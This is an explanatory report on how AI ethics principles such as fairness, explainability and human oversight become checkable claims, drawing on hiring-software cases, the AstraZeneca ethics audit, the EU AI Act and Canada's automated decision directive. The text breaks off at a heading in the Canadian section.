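# AI ethics principles in organisational practice: what explainability and bias claims can assure

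## From an ethics principle to a claim that can be checked

AI ethics principles are short public statements about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many of them since about 2016. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews of such documents, one covering 200 guidelines, and found that transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability recur in most. The principles matter especially for automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system makes or that its output determines in practice. Software that ranks job applicants is a common example. The organisation that develops the system is its provider, and the one that uses it is its deployer.

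Suppose a provider tells employers that its hiring software is "fair, explainable and under human control". Real suppliers make similar claims. The hiring-software firm Eightfold, in *Certified, recognized, trusted*, told customers that its certificate for managing AI covers human oversight and transparency. Dayforce (2026), which sells personnel software, linked a similar certificate to developing AI in ways that "promote fairness, security, and trust". Nobody can check such claims until their terms are defined. To check "fair", a person needs to know which groups to compare, at which stage of hiring, and how large a difference counts. "Explainable" doesn't specify what the provider explains, to whom, or whether the explanation matches what the software did. "Under human control" may mean only that someone has the power to overrule a ranking, even if they never notice when they should.

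### The shared principles and their critics

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, revised it in 2024, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. UNESCO's member states adopted their own recommendation in 2021. An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which contain seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination.

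The OECD's wording shows how much these texts leave open. Fairness appears in a list of values to respect, without a definition. Organisations should provide for human oversight "in a manner appropriate to the context" and give people plain information about the factors or logic behind a decision "where feasible and useful". Such qualifiers are hard to avoid in a text that covers both weather models and hiring, but they let the organisation making the promise decide what is appropriate, feasible and useful.

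Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, considered this a serious weakness. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, and he asked why they work better in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty of care. They also have a long professional history of working out what good conduct is, tested ways of putting principles into routine practice, and boards and courts that punish failure. He argued that AI developers had little of this. He also cited a meta-analysis, which found that merely having a professional code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The gap between medicine and AI has since narrowed somewhat. The EU, for example, has passed binding law on AI.

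Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, accepted much of the criticism but thought part of it unfair. A constitution also gives no practical guidance on regulating medical appliances, they argued, but nobody calls it useless for that reason. In their view, the problem is with the tools meant to turn principles into design choices. Many are so flexible that a company can pick whichever interpretation of fairness suits it, while others are so strict that they impose one interpretation where society has not agreed on any.

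Practitioners' accounts suggest that they care about ethics but lack practical support. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six for *Operationalising AI ethics*. Of those surveyed, 91% called ethical design very important, yet fewer than two-thirds felt sure whom to approach with a concern. Only 13% had used design specifications for ethics, while 28% said they would find them useful. The sample is small. Recruitment through social media and mailing lists probably attracted people who already cared about the subject, so the low figures for practical support are, if anything, more striking.

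### One principle, step by step

Take an invented employer that uses software to shortlist applicants. Its *principle* is that the software should treat applicants fairly.

The *requirement* turns this into a test the software can fail. The software must shortlist qualified women and qualified men at rates no more than five percentage points apart. Somebody had to choose to compare by sex rather than age, to measure shortlisting rather than hiring, and to allow a gap of five points rather than two. Another employer might instead require that shortlisted women and men turn out equally good at the job, and the two requirements can conflict. Nearly everyone agrees on fairness, but Mittelstadt's argument implies that this agreement does not extend to the five-point limit, which needs its own justification.

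A *control* is the routine for catching a breach. Before each new version goes live, an analyst runs it on past applications, and a named manager holds it back if the gap is too wide.

The *evidence* is the record of that test. Suppose the analyst uses 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women. The software shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 120 of the women (24%), and the manager holds the software back. A revised version shortlists 145 men (29%) and 130 women (26%), and passes.

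This evidence supports only the narrow *claim* that, in a test on 1,000 qualified past applicants, this version shortlisted women at a rate three percentage points below that of men. It does not support the much broader claim "Our software is fair". With 500 people in each group, chance alone can move the measured gap by five or six points in either direction, so the true gap could still be above the employer's limit. The test also does not show how the software would treat older applicants, next year's applicants, or applicants to another employer that sets it up differently.

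*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a framework in which internal auditors take a company's declared principles as the standard and ask, before release, how a system might fail to meet them. Even vague principles are then of some use, because they give auditors something to hold the company to. But an audit before release covers only part of a system's life. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues wanted checks at three points: whether developers are building the right system, whether they are building it in the right way, and whether it still works as it should once in use. They warned that a single test done to earn a quality mark can do harm by creating a false sense of security.

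### Evidence about process and evidence about outcomes

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about a system, through evidence they can assess. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this into measuring, evaluating and communicating. The choice of what to measure matters. The manager's signature on the test form is evidence about process, because it shows that a step took place, while the shortlisting rates of 29% and 26% are evidence about outcomes.

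Technical standards can be divided in a similar way. The UK government sorted the standards relevant to a bias audit, which checks a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, by the question each helps to answer. Some concern what "bias" means, and others concern which metrics to use or what result is good enough to deploy. It placed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard behind the Eightfold and Dayforce certificates, under the different question of what governance processes the organisation has in place. A company can therefore hold the certificate honestly without its customers knowing how often the software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant.

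Process evidence is still useful alongside measured results, but neither can replace the other. A good error rate from last spring is of little use if nobody is responsible for measuring it again, and a management standard can require an organisation to give someone that job.

It also matters who does the checking. In 2020 the EU expert group added to its guidelines an assessment list that developers and deployers fill in about their own systems. Self-assessment costs little and draws on people who know the system, but those people also decide which questions are hard and what counts as a pass. A customer, such as an employer, has more reason to be strict and can see what happened to its own applicants, but it can rarely see the model or the training data. An independent assessor needs access to both the developer and the customer, and often does not get it. According to the UK government's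 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), companies may hold back information for commercial reasons or for fear of weakening their security. The roadmap also describes the quality of services on the British assurance market, which has more than 524 companies, as "currently unclear".

In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools for trustworthy AI in an OECD catalogue in July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks. The count does not show whether any of the tools work. Most were for transparency, fairness or robustness, and comparatively few were for explainability. The marks mainly covered testing and operation, with little on design and data collection, where many problems start.

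### What the three words involve

**Explainable.** An explanation can cover a whole model (what tends to push applicants up or down the ranking) or a single decision (why this applicant came 212th). It can be built into the model or produced afterwards. If the software adds five points for each year of experience and ten for a required licence, the sum is the explanation, and anyone can redo it. A neural network with millions of internal weights can't be read this way, so developers use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have had to differ to change the result, such as "with two more years of experience, the applicant would have made the shortlist".

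Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect what produced the output. A method may credit an applicant's experience when the model relied on the applicant's postcode, and the applicant cannot tell. Even a faithful explanation may not help someone contest the decision. Developers seem to think less about contesting decisions than about explaining them. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the interviews, and people's ability to challenge a system came up in eight. The interviewees mostly chose which principles to discuss, so the figures reflect what seemed relevant to their own work, much of which was research far from decisions about individuals.

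**Fair.** Bias can enter long before anyone trains a model. Papademas and colleagues (2025) recount that by 2015 Amazon had realised its recruiting software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Such a result can arise in several ways, which call for different checks.

The data may contain too few people from some group for the model to learn much about them. Counting the people in each group will reveal this, but it will not reveal bad labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model learns from. If the label for a good applicant is "a manager hired this person", the model learns the managers' preferences along with their judgement. The organisation may also have measured the wrong thing. For example, an employer that wants good work may record unbroken years of service, which counts against people who took parental leave. Other inputs may be proxies, meaning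 that they carry information about a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. Deleting the column marked "sex" does not remove career gaps, part-time jobs or the names of women's colleges from the data. Sanderson and colleagues' interviewees raised a practical worry that the people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data.

Labels need particular scrutiny because they can bias both the model and the test used to check it. If past managers undervalued women, software that copies their choices will match the record equally well for women and men, so an analyst who compares error rates measured against that record will find nothing wrong.

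**Under human control.** Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop a system. Under the EU guidelines, a person may take part in each decision ("in the loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("on the loop"), or decide whether and when to use it at all ("in command"). All of these are vulnerable to automation bias, people's tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong, so a job description that grants the power to overrule is evidence about process only. Suppose a recruiter reviews 400 of the software's recommendations and overrules four. The software may be excellent, or the recruiter may have stopped reading the recommendations, and the log would look the same in both cases. To find out, the employer would have to include recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the recruiter catches.

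### Four questions for each case

Checking an organisation's claim means asking what it claimed, what evidence it relied on, and what that evidence established and missed. The personnel-software company Workday is an example of how widely the answers can differ.

In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced two third-party accreditations of its AI governance programme, one of them under ISO/IEC 42001, and presented them as affirming its leadership in building AI responsibly. The evidence was an outside review of how the company manages AI, which gives some reason to believe that Workday has a working system of responsibilities and procedures. The review does not establish how older, Black or disabled applicants fare when an employer uses Workday's software.

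In the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The allegations remain unproven, but a federal judge has refused to dismiss the claims, as Sellers reported in June in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. In November Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

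Workday also told the court that two different companies had built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. If so, no single error rate could describe "Workday's AI". Useful evidence about outcomes would have to cover a specific feature, employer and period, and the employer would have to supply much of it.

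## AstraZeneca: an ethics audit inside a company

Outside reviews of how a company manages AI, like the one Workday announced, usually give the public little more than a certificate. The drug maker AstraZeneca let two researchers observe such a review from the inside. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI ethics, which took place in the last quarter of 2021. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from naming the auditor, a large professional services firm.

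### The principles and the people meant to apply them

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. In November 2020 its board published five principles. The company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial".

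A compliance document then explained each principle in a few sentences. Under fairness, the company would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and treat people equitably in the design and outcomes of its systems. This is more specific than the single word "fair", but unlike the five-point limit in the hiring example, it isn't a requirement that a system could fail. A team that tried and failed to find inclusive data has arguably met this commitment.

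Writing the principles took over six months, and embedding them took another year. AstraZeneca is decentralised, so each business area could set up its own AI governance as long as it fitted the principles. The company supported the business areas with an online playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI, and with an internal consultancy that advised projects and monitored their governance. A new "AI resolution board" reviewed high-risk uses. About four full-time staff coordinated this work during 2020 and 2021.

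### What the auditors examined

An ethics-based audit checks whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with a set of moral principles or norms, in this case AstraZeneca's own. The company's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and the outside firm carried it out. Staff first held internal meetings to prepare. In a second set of meetings they answered the auditors' questions and supplied documents, and afterwards they met to evaluate the results.

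The auditors reviewed governance across the company. They checked whether its processes were sound and complete, and whether the business areas followed them. They also examined selected AI projects in depth, but there too they relied on interviews and sample documents. For example, they asked how a team had collected and cleaned its data, or what could show that a system was fair. They did not review source code or datasets in detail, and they did not test any model. One employee was puzzled and said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

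The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, roughly equivalent to three or four people working full time. Mökander and Floridi give no price and call the audit "relatively light-touch".

The auditors gathered evidence about process, not outcomes. In a hypothetical audit of tumour-detection software, they could ask whether the team had considered which patients might be missing from the training data. But to find out whether the software misses more tumours in women than in men, someone would have to run it on scans with known diagnoses and compare the errors.

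Mökander and Floridi defended the choice to audit processes on the grounds that such an audit needs less access to confidential data and can improve systems that nobody has built yet. But they accepted that without technical tests it cannot produce verifiable claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. The limit seems wider than that, because without looking at outputs the auditors could not have verified even an unchanging model's error rate on the day of the audit.

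### Where the audit ran into difficulty

The company first had to decide which systems the principles covered. One manager insisted that the team did no AI, only large-scale analytics with long-established statistical techniques. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods that already worked well. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a companion paper written with three AstraZeneca employees, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) recalled "countless meetings" on the subject.

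In the end the company listed examples of what its rules cover instead of settling on a precise definition. The rules don't cover a standard statistical test that an analyst runs while exploring data, but they do cover an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, because it informs a decision about people. Staff then rate each system as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how far it acts without human judgement.

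This was practical, but it made a full inventory of the company's AI systems hard to compile. Without one, the auditors depended on the business areas to choose the projects for in-depth review. There is no sign that anyone hid a weak project, but a manager who believes the team does no AI is unlikely to put its work forward. Projects chosen this way are not a safe basis for generalising about the rest of the company.

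Applying one standard across the company was also hard. The research division built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage data, while the commercial division mostly used analytics software and its data work was scattered. Researchers tended to think of risk to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Even during the audit, some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document. Mökander and Floridi suggested using uniform checks for legal compliance and letting each area adapt the more open-ended questions about risk. That is reasonable, though it makes it harder to compare how well divisions manage risk.

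When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data", and referred them to the external partner. Examining only systems built in-house would also give managers a reason to outsource riskier projects. The researchers therefore recommended adding ethical criteria to purchasing and to contracts with research partners.

For assurance, the most important difficulty is measuring improvement. Numerical targets encourage gaming, and yes-or-no checklists can turn an audit into box-ticking. The auditors used open-ended questions instead, and Mökander and Floridi concluded that the main purpose of metrics here is to prompt discussion and inform design. This approach may well help a development team, but it does not show a patient or a regulator whether the principles have made any system fairer. The researchers did not try to measure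 this.

Four years later, the way AstraZeneca managed risk and approvals was "still evolving", according to CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025). In the article, the company's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, described AI governance as part of the central data office, with business leaders choosing their own projects.

### How typical AstraZeneca is

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but also belong to it.

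They found that companies had made progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on a few motivated individuals or started only after outsiders complained. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, established testing procedures and regular documentation. Companies have also adopted more formal internal policies, and some now consider possible bias when they first define the problem a system should solve.

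The remaining problems mostly involve incentives, authority and tools. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams had too few people and too little time, and managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Review boards that might have overruled them were rare and often lacked clear authority. Startups faced greater difficulties than large firms.

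More than 120 papers also found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training they needed. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which leaves in place other data that correlate with sex. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then picked some to justify the model. Over 100 papers described tools and guidelines as too abstract for the work at hand. Many tools test a finished model's outputs but offer little help with choosing data or defining the problem. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a separate review, similarly found that the barriers are systemic while the technical remedies are narrow.

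These counts show how often researchers came across a problem, not what share of companies have it. Most of the research took place in Western countries, and little of it dealt with generative AI. Even so, AstraZeneca's difficulties look fairly ordinary. Drug makers have long handled sensitive data under strict rules, as Mökander and colleagues pointed out, and AstraZeneca could pay for coordinators and an outside auditor, so a small software firm would probably find the same work harder.

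AstraZeneca's audit was also typical in some ways. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 AI ethics auditors in seven countries in 2022. Their audits followed the stages of a financial audit (planning, performing and reporting), but tended to have no external reporting or measures of success, and little involvement of the people affected. AstraZeneca's audit was likewise meant for decision-makers inside the company.

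### Is there really a "gap"?

Much of this research describes a gap between principles and practice, which tools and training are supposed to bridge. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think the metaphor is misleading because it suggests that principles and practices are separate, that one leads to the other in a straight line, and that both stay fixed. In the three startups they studied, people revised their principles and practices together, and what they valued changed with circumstances.

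Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) extend the argument in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, using 14 interviews about AI for combating human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field is committed to a social purpose, so indifference or greed cannot easily explain why ethical concerns disappear. They found that concerns get lost at different points. Some people never notice a problem, some notice it but decide that something else matters more, and some take it seriously but lack the time or authority to act. Sometimes a team builds in a safeguard but later narrows it or fails to maintain it.

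They also argue that many ethical choices look purely technical when people make them. For instance, some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team that chooses those features as indicators is deciding who comes under suspicion, even if it sees the choice as technical.

Both studies are small, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no survivors of trafficking. Still, their account implies that ethics training might help the AstraZeneca manager who saw no AI in the team's work but wouldn't help the employee who asked a partner for data and didn't get it.

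Despite the criticism of the metaphor, an audit still needs principles that stay fixed long enough to be compared with what people did. Principles may well evolve through practice, but if a company can revise a promise whenever it proves awkward, no outsider can check whether the company kept it.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use "ethics washing" for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*). AstraZeneca's audit gives them some grounds for the charge. The company wrote the norms, commissioned the auditor and, through its business areas, selected the projects, and the audit did not include testing any models. Mökander and Floridi themselves listed a stronger brand among the benefits of publishing the principles.

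Deng and colleagues add that evaluators hired by a company are not truly independent, because the company decides what they assess and on what terms. They also warn that procedures can satisfy the authorities without changing much. They cite research on employers that responded to anti-discrimination law by building up compliance procedures, which courts treated as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practices stayed the same.

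Defenders can reply that a process audit makes changes inside a company that later checks depend on. Someone has to answer the auditor's questions, which makes particular people responsible. The auditor needs a list of systems to choose from, which gives the company a reason to compile one, although AstraZeneca's audit went ahead without one. The audit documents are also a record that others can later use against the company. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and it led business areas to set up ways of showing that they followed them. An audit report that stays inside the company is also of little use as advertising, although it is of little use to patients either.

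However, records made for an auditor may not be good. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, ran a workshop with eight members of the development team at a startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The developers welcomed logging, which helped them trace faults that customers reported. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, because these seemed to serve auditors more than the product. If that attitude is common, audits based on documents will often rely on the ones developers took the least care over.

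A programme can also be weak without being dishonest. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* argues that values inevitably narrow as people turn principles into actions, often without anyone intending it. It suggests asking how reversible the narrowing is and whether it responds to complaints from outsiders. AstraZeneca's audit does poorly on that test because it reported to insiders. But a customer or regulator would struggle to establish intentions, and can learn more by asking which decisions changed. One AstraZeneca employee said that working with the ethics team "gave me new points to consider". A record of the resolution board delaying or redesigning a high-risk project, with its reasons, would be much stronger evidence that the principles constrained anyone.

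## The EU AI Act: oversight, data quality and explanation as legal duties

AstraZeneca wrote its own principles and chose who would audit them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes human oversight, data quality and explanation legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Others, covered by Annex I, are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses.

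As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set their start dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and a year later for AI in regulated products, as Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) recounts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The EU's legislators signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication in the Official Journal.

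### What the provider has to do

Suppose the company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the tool's life by identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. A risk file and a dated test plan with results would show that it had done so. The five-percentage-point limit from the earlier shortlisting example could be one of these thresholds, but the Act sets no figure, so another provider could choose ten points and argue that ten suits the tool's purpose.

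Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test the tool. The provider must keep track of where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what it assumes they measure. Stating that assumption could expose biased labels, such as managers' past hiring choices. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate measures" against them. Its evidence would be a description of each dataset and a report on the bias examination. The Commission's online summary of the article calls for data "free of errors", but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

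To look for bias against an ethnic minority, the provider needs to know which applicants belong to it. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are outside these special categories, so comparing women and men is legally easier. The 2026 regulation added an Article 4a, which already applies and lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. The provider must first establish that it cannot do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must then pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who sees them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Its records must explain why it needed them.

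An earlier version of this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The conditions protect applicants, but they may make assurance harder. An outside auditor who arrives after the data has been deleted can read the provider's bias report but cannot repeat the test. An employer that has asked applicants about their ethnicity may also be unable to pass the answers to the provider, which is often the only party able to change the model.

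Under Article 13, the tool must come with instructions for use that cover its accuracy in testing, what could reduce that accuracy, what risks to expect, and how people should oversee it. The instructions must include its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and its ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". These qualifiers give providers much the same discretion as the OECD's "where feasible and useful", and they apply to two of the things an employer would most want to know. A provider of hiring software would struggle to defend leaving out a comparison between women and men, but the article does not expressly require one. The instructions go to the employer, and Article 13 does not entitle applicants to see them.

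Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiters overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its rankings, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. A specification of the override function, on-screen warnings and training material would all be evidence of compliance, but they would not establish that recruiters notice a bad ranking.

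*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this awareness duty hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for hiring, where the provider can put a warning on the screen but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has for each applicant.

Article 17 requires providers to cover these tasks in a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for designing and testing the tool, managing its data, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. The system must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. Under the 2026 regulation, the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size, but even a small provider must keep the rigour needed to comply.

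### What the employer has to do

Article 26 sets out the employer's main duties as deployer. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before using such a system on its existing workforce, it must inform the workers and their representatives. Training records, the logs and the notice to applicants would be the evidence of compliance. A written assignment of authority is easy to produce, but it is worth little if recruiters have to justify overruling the tool but not agreeing with it.

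Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks applicants with the tool would have to write an assessment before first use, but most private employers would not. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists what the assessment covers, including how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom this will affect, the risks to them, the oversight measures, and what will happen if things go wrong. The council would also have to notify the supervising authority of the results. Because the assessment is a forecast, it can show that officials thought about older applicants, but not how the tool treats them.

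Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant may have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III uses where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer would comply by sending an explanation on request. It might explain that the software ranked the applicant 212th, that a recruiter reviewed only the top 50, and that relevant experience counted most.

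Whether such a letter is enough is debatable. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. That would probably require more than a list of important factors, because an applicant also needs to know what the tool recorded about them to spot a mistake. Article 86 also does not mention faithfulness. The provider owes the employer explanatory information only "where applicable", so an employer could promise an explanation that it cannot produce.

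The start date of this right is also unclear. The 2026 regulation postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading the right began on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. An applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 would therefore face a serious objection. Data protection law contains a separate right to explanation that does not depend on this timetable.

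### Who checks

The provider of the ranking tool carries out its own conformity assessment. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III category except biometrics, where some systems need an outside assessor (a notified body). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements on risk, data, transparency, oversight and accuracy, and checks that the development process matched the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

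This differs from the voluntary self-assessment list that the EU expert group published in 2020, because the provider is legally responsible for what it signs. National authorities can demand the documentation and act against a provider that got it wrong. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through those authorities. But these checks mostly happen after the tool is on sale and only once somebody suspects a problem, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool ranked anyone else. The Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring tools and other Annex III systems, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

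Harmonised standards are supposed to make self-assessment less subjective. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. An authority can rebut this presumption with evidence that the system does not meet them. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show for itself that it meets those duties.

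EN 18286, on quality management, was the only planned standard published by December 2026, and the rest were unfinished. Sources disagree about its date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the standards bodies, announced on 30 July that the standard "has been published". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, says it entered into force on 14 October. Neither date shows whether providers can rely on it, because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, as CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains.

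The British standards body BSI nevertheless promoted its edition in July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). That claim is too broad because, even after a citation, a quality-management standard would support a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. It could not establish that the ranking tool's data meet Article 10 or that recruiters can oversee the tool as Article 14 requires.

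### What a management-system certificate shows

A company can also hire an outside auditor to certify its management system under either EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard used for Workday's accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how any organisation manages the AI it develops or uses, and is not a harmonised standard under the Act. EN 18286 is written for providers that must comply with the Act, and its procedures follow Article 17.

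Under either standard, the auditor examines the organisation. Suppose a provider sells two ranking tools. In tests on qualified applicants, one shortlists women at a rate two percentage points below men's, and the other twelve points below. An auditor might find that the company has a procedure for bias tests, that trained staff carried them out, and that a manager signed the results. If the company's own limit is fifteen points, both tools pass, and the certificate covers the company that makes them. An employer that sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the tool it is buying has the two-point gap or the twelve-point one.

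The certificate is still some reason to expect that someone will repeat the tests after an update. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor had looked at failed tests and confirmed that the company did not release those versions. But the Act divides the assessment of hiring tools awkwardly, because an independent certifier may examine the company's procedures while the provider itself judges whether the particular tool meets the law.

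### Was the delay justified?

The 2026 regulation attributes the delay to practical problems. Standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all late, which made compliance more expensive than the EU had expected. This reasoning is persuasive for the bias duties. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists European standards on dataset quality and on managing bias as still in development and not yet numbered. A provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to work out alone what "appropriate measures" against bias meant. It might also have been unsure whether its system counted as high-risk, because the Commission's guidance on that question was still a draft in mid-August, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft.

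Critics think the EU has postponed the problem without fixing it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", says they only gave the EU more time, and argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems. People who worry about applicants can agree that little has changed but conclude that the Act regulates these systems too little, since self-assessment and the loose wording on group performance will still be there in December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely on discrimination and data protection law, which does not require a provider to prepare this evidence before it sells a tool.

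The case for waiting is also weaker for some duties than for others. A provider may need a technical standard to measure bias consistently, but an employer does not need one to tell applicants that software is ranking them, to keep logs, or to give a trained recruiter the authority to overrule a ranking. The EU postponed these duties along with the harder ones. It did at least set fixed dates, whereas the Commission had first proposed making the delay depend on the readiness of standards and other support. The duties will begin in December 2027 even if the bias standard is late again.

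The high-risk rules may never apply to some tools. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale exempts later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives providers sixteen more months to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using a 2027 ranking tool with no such deadline, but hiring software changes often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

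## Canada's federal directive: scoring a system's impact and reversibility

Canada's federal government gives each system a score, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire about a system and publish the results before launch. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties.

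The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It protects people outside Canada as well as residents. It covers systems that replace or assist human judgement in decisions affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer has the final say and even if the system uses no AI. For example, it covers software that sorts applications by complexity if a machine defined the criteria, but not software that only checks whether an applicant is over 18, as a regulation requires. The directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, and national security systems. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

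### How the questionnaire produces a level

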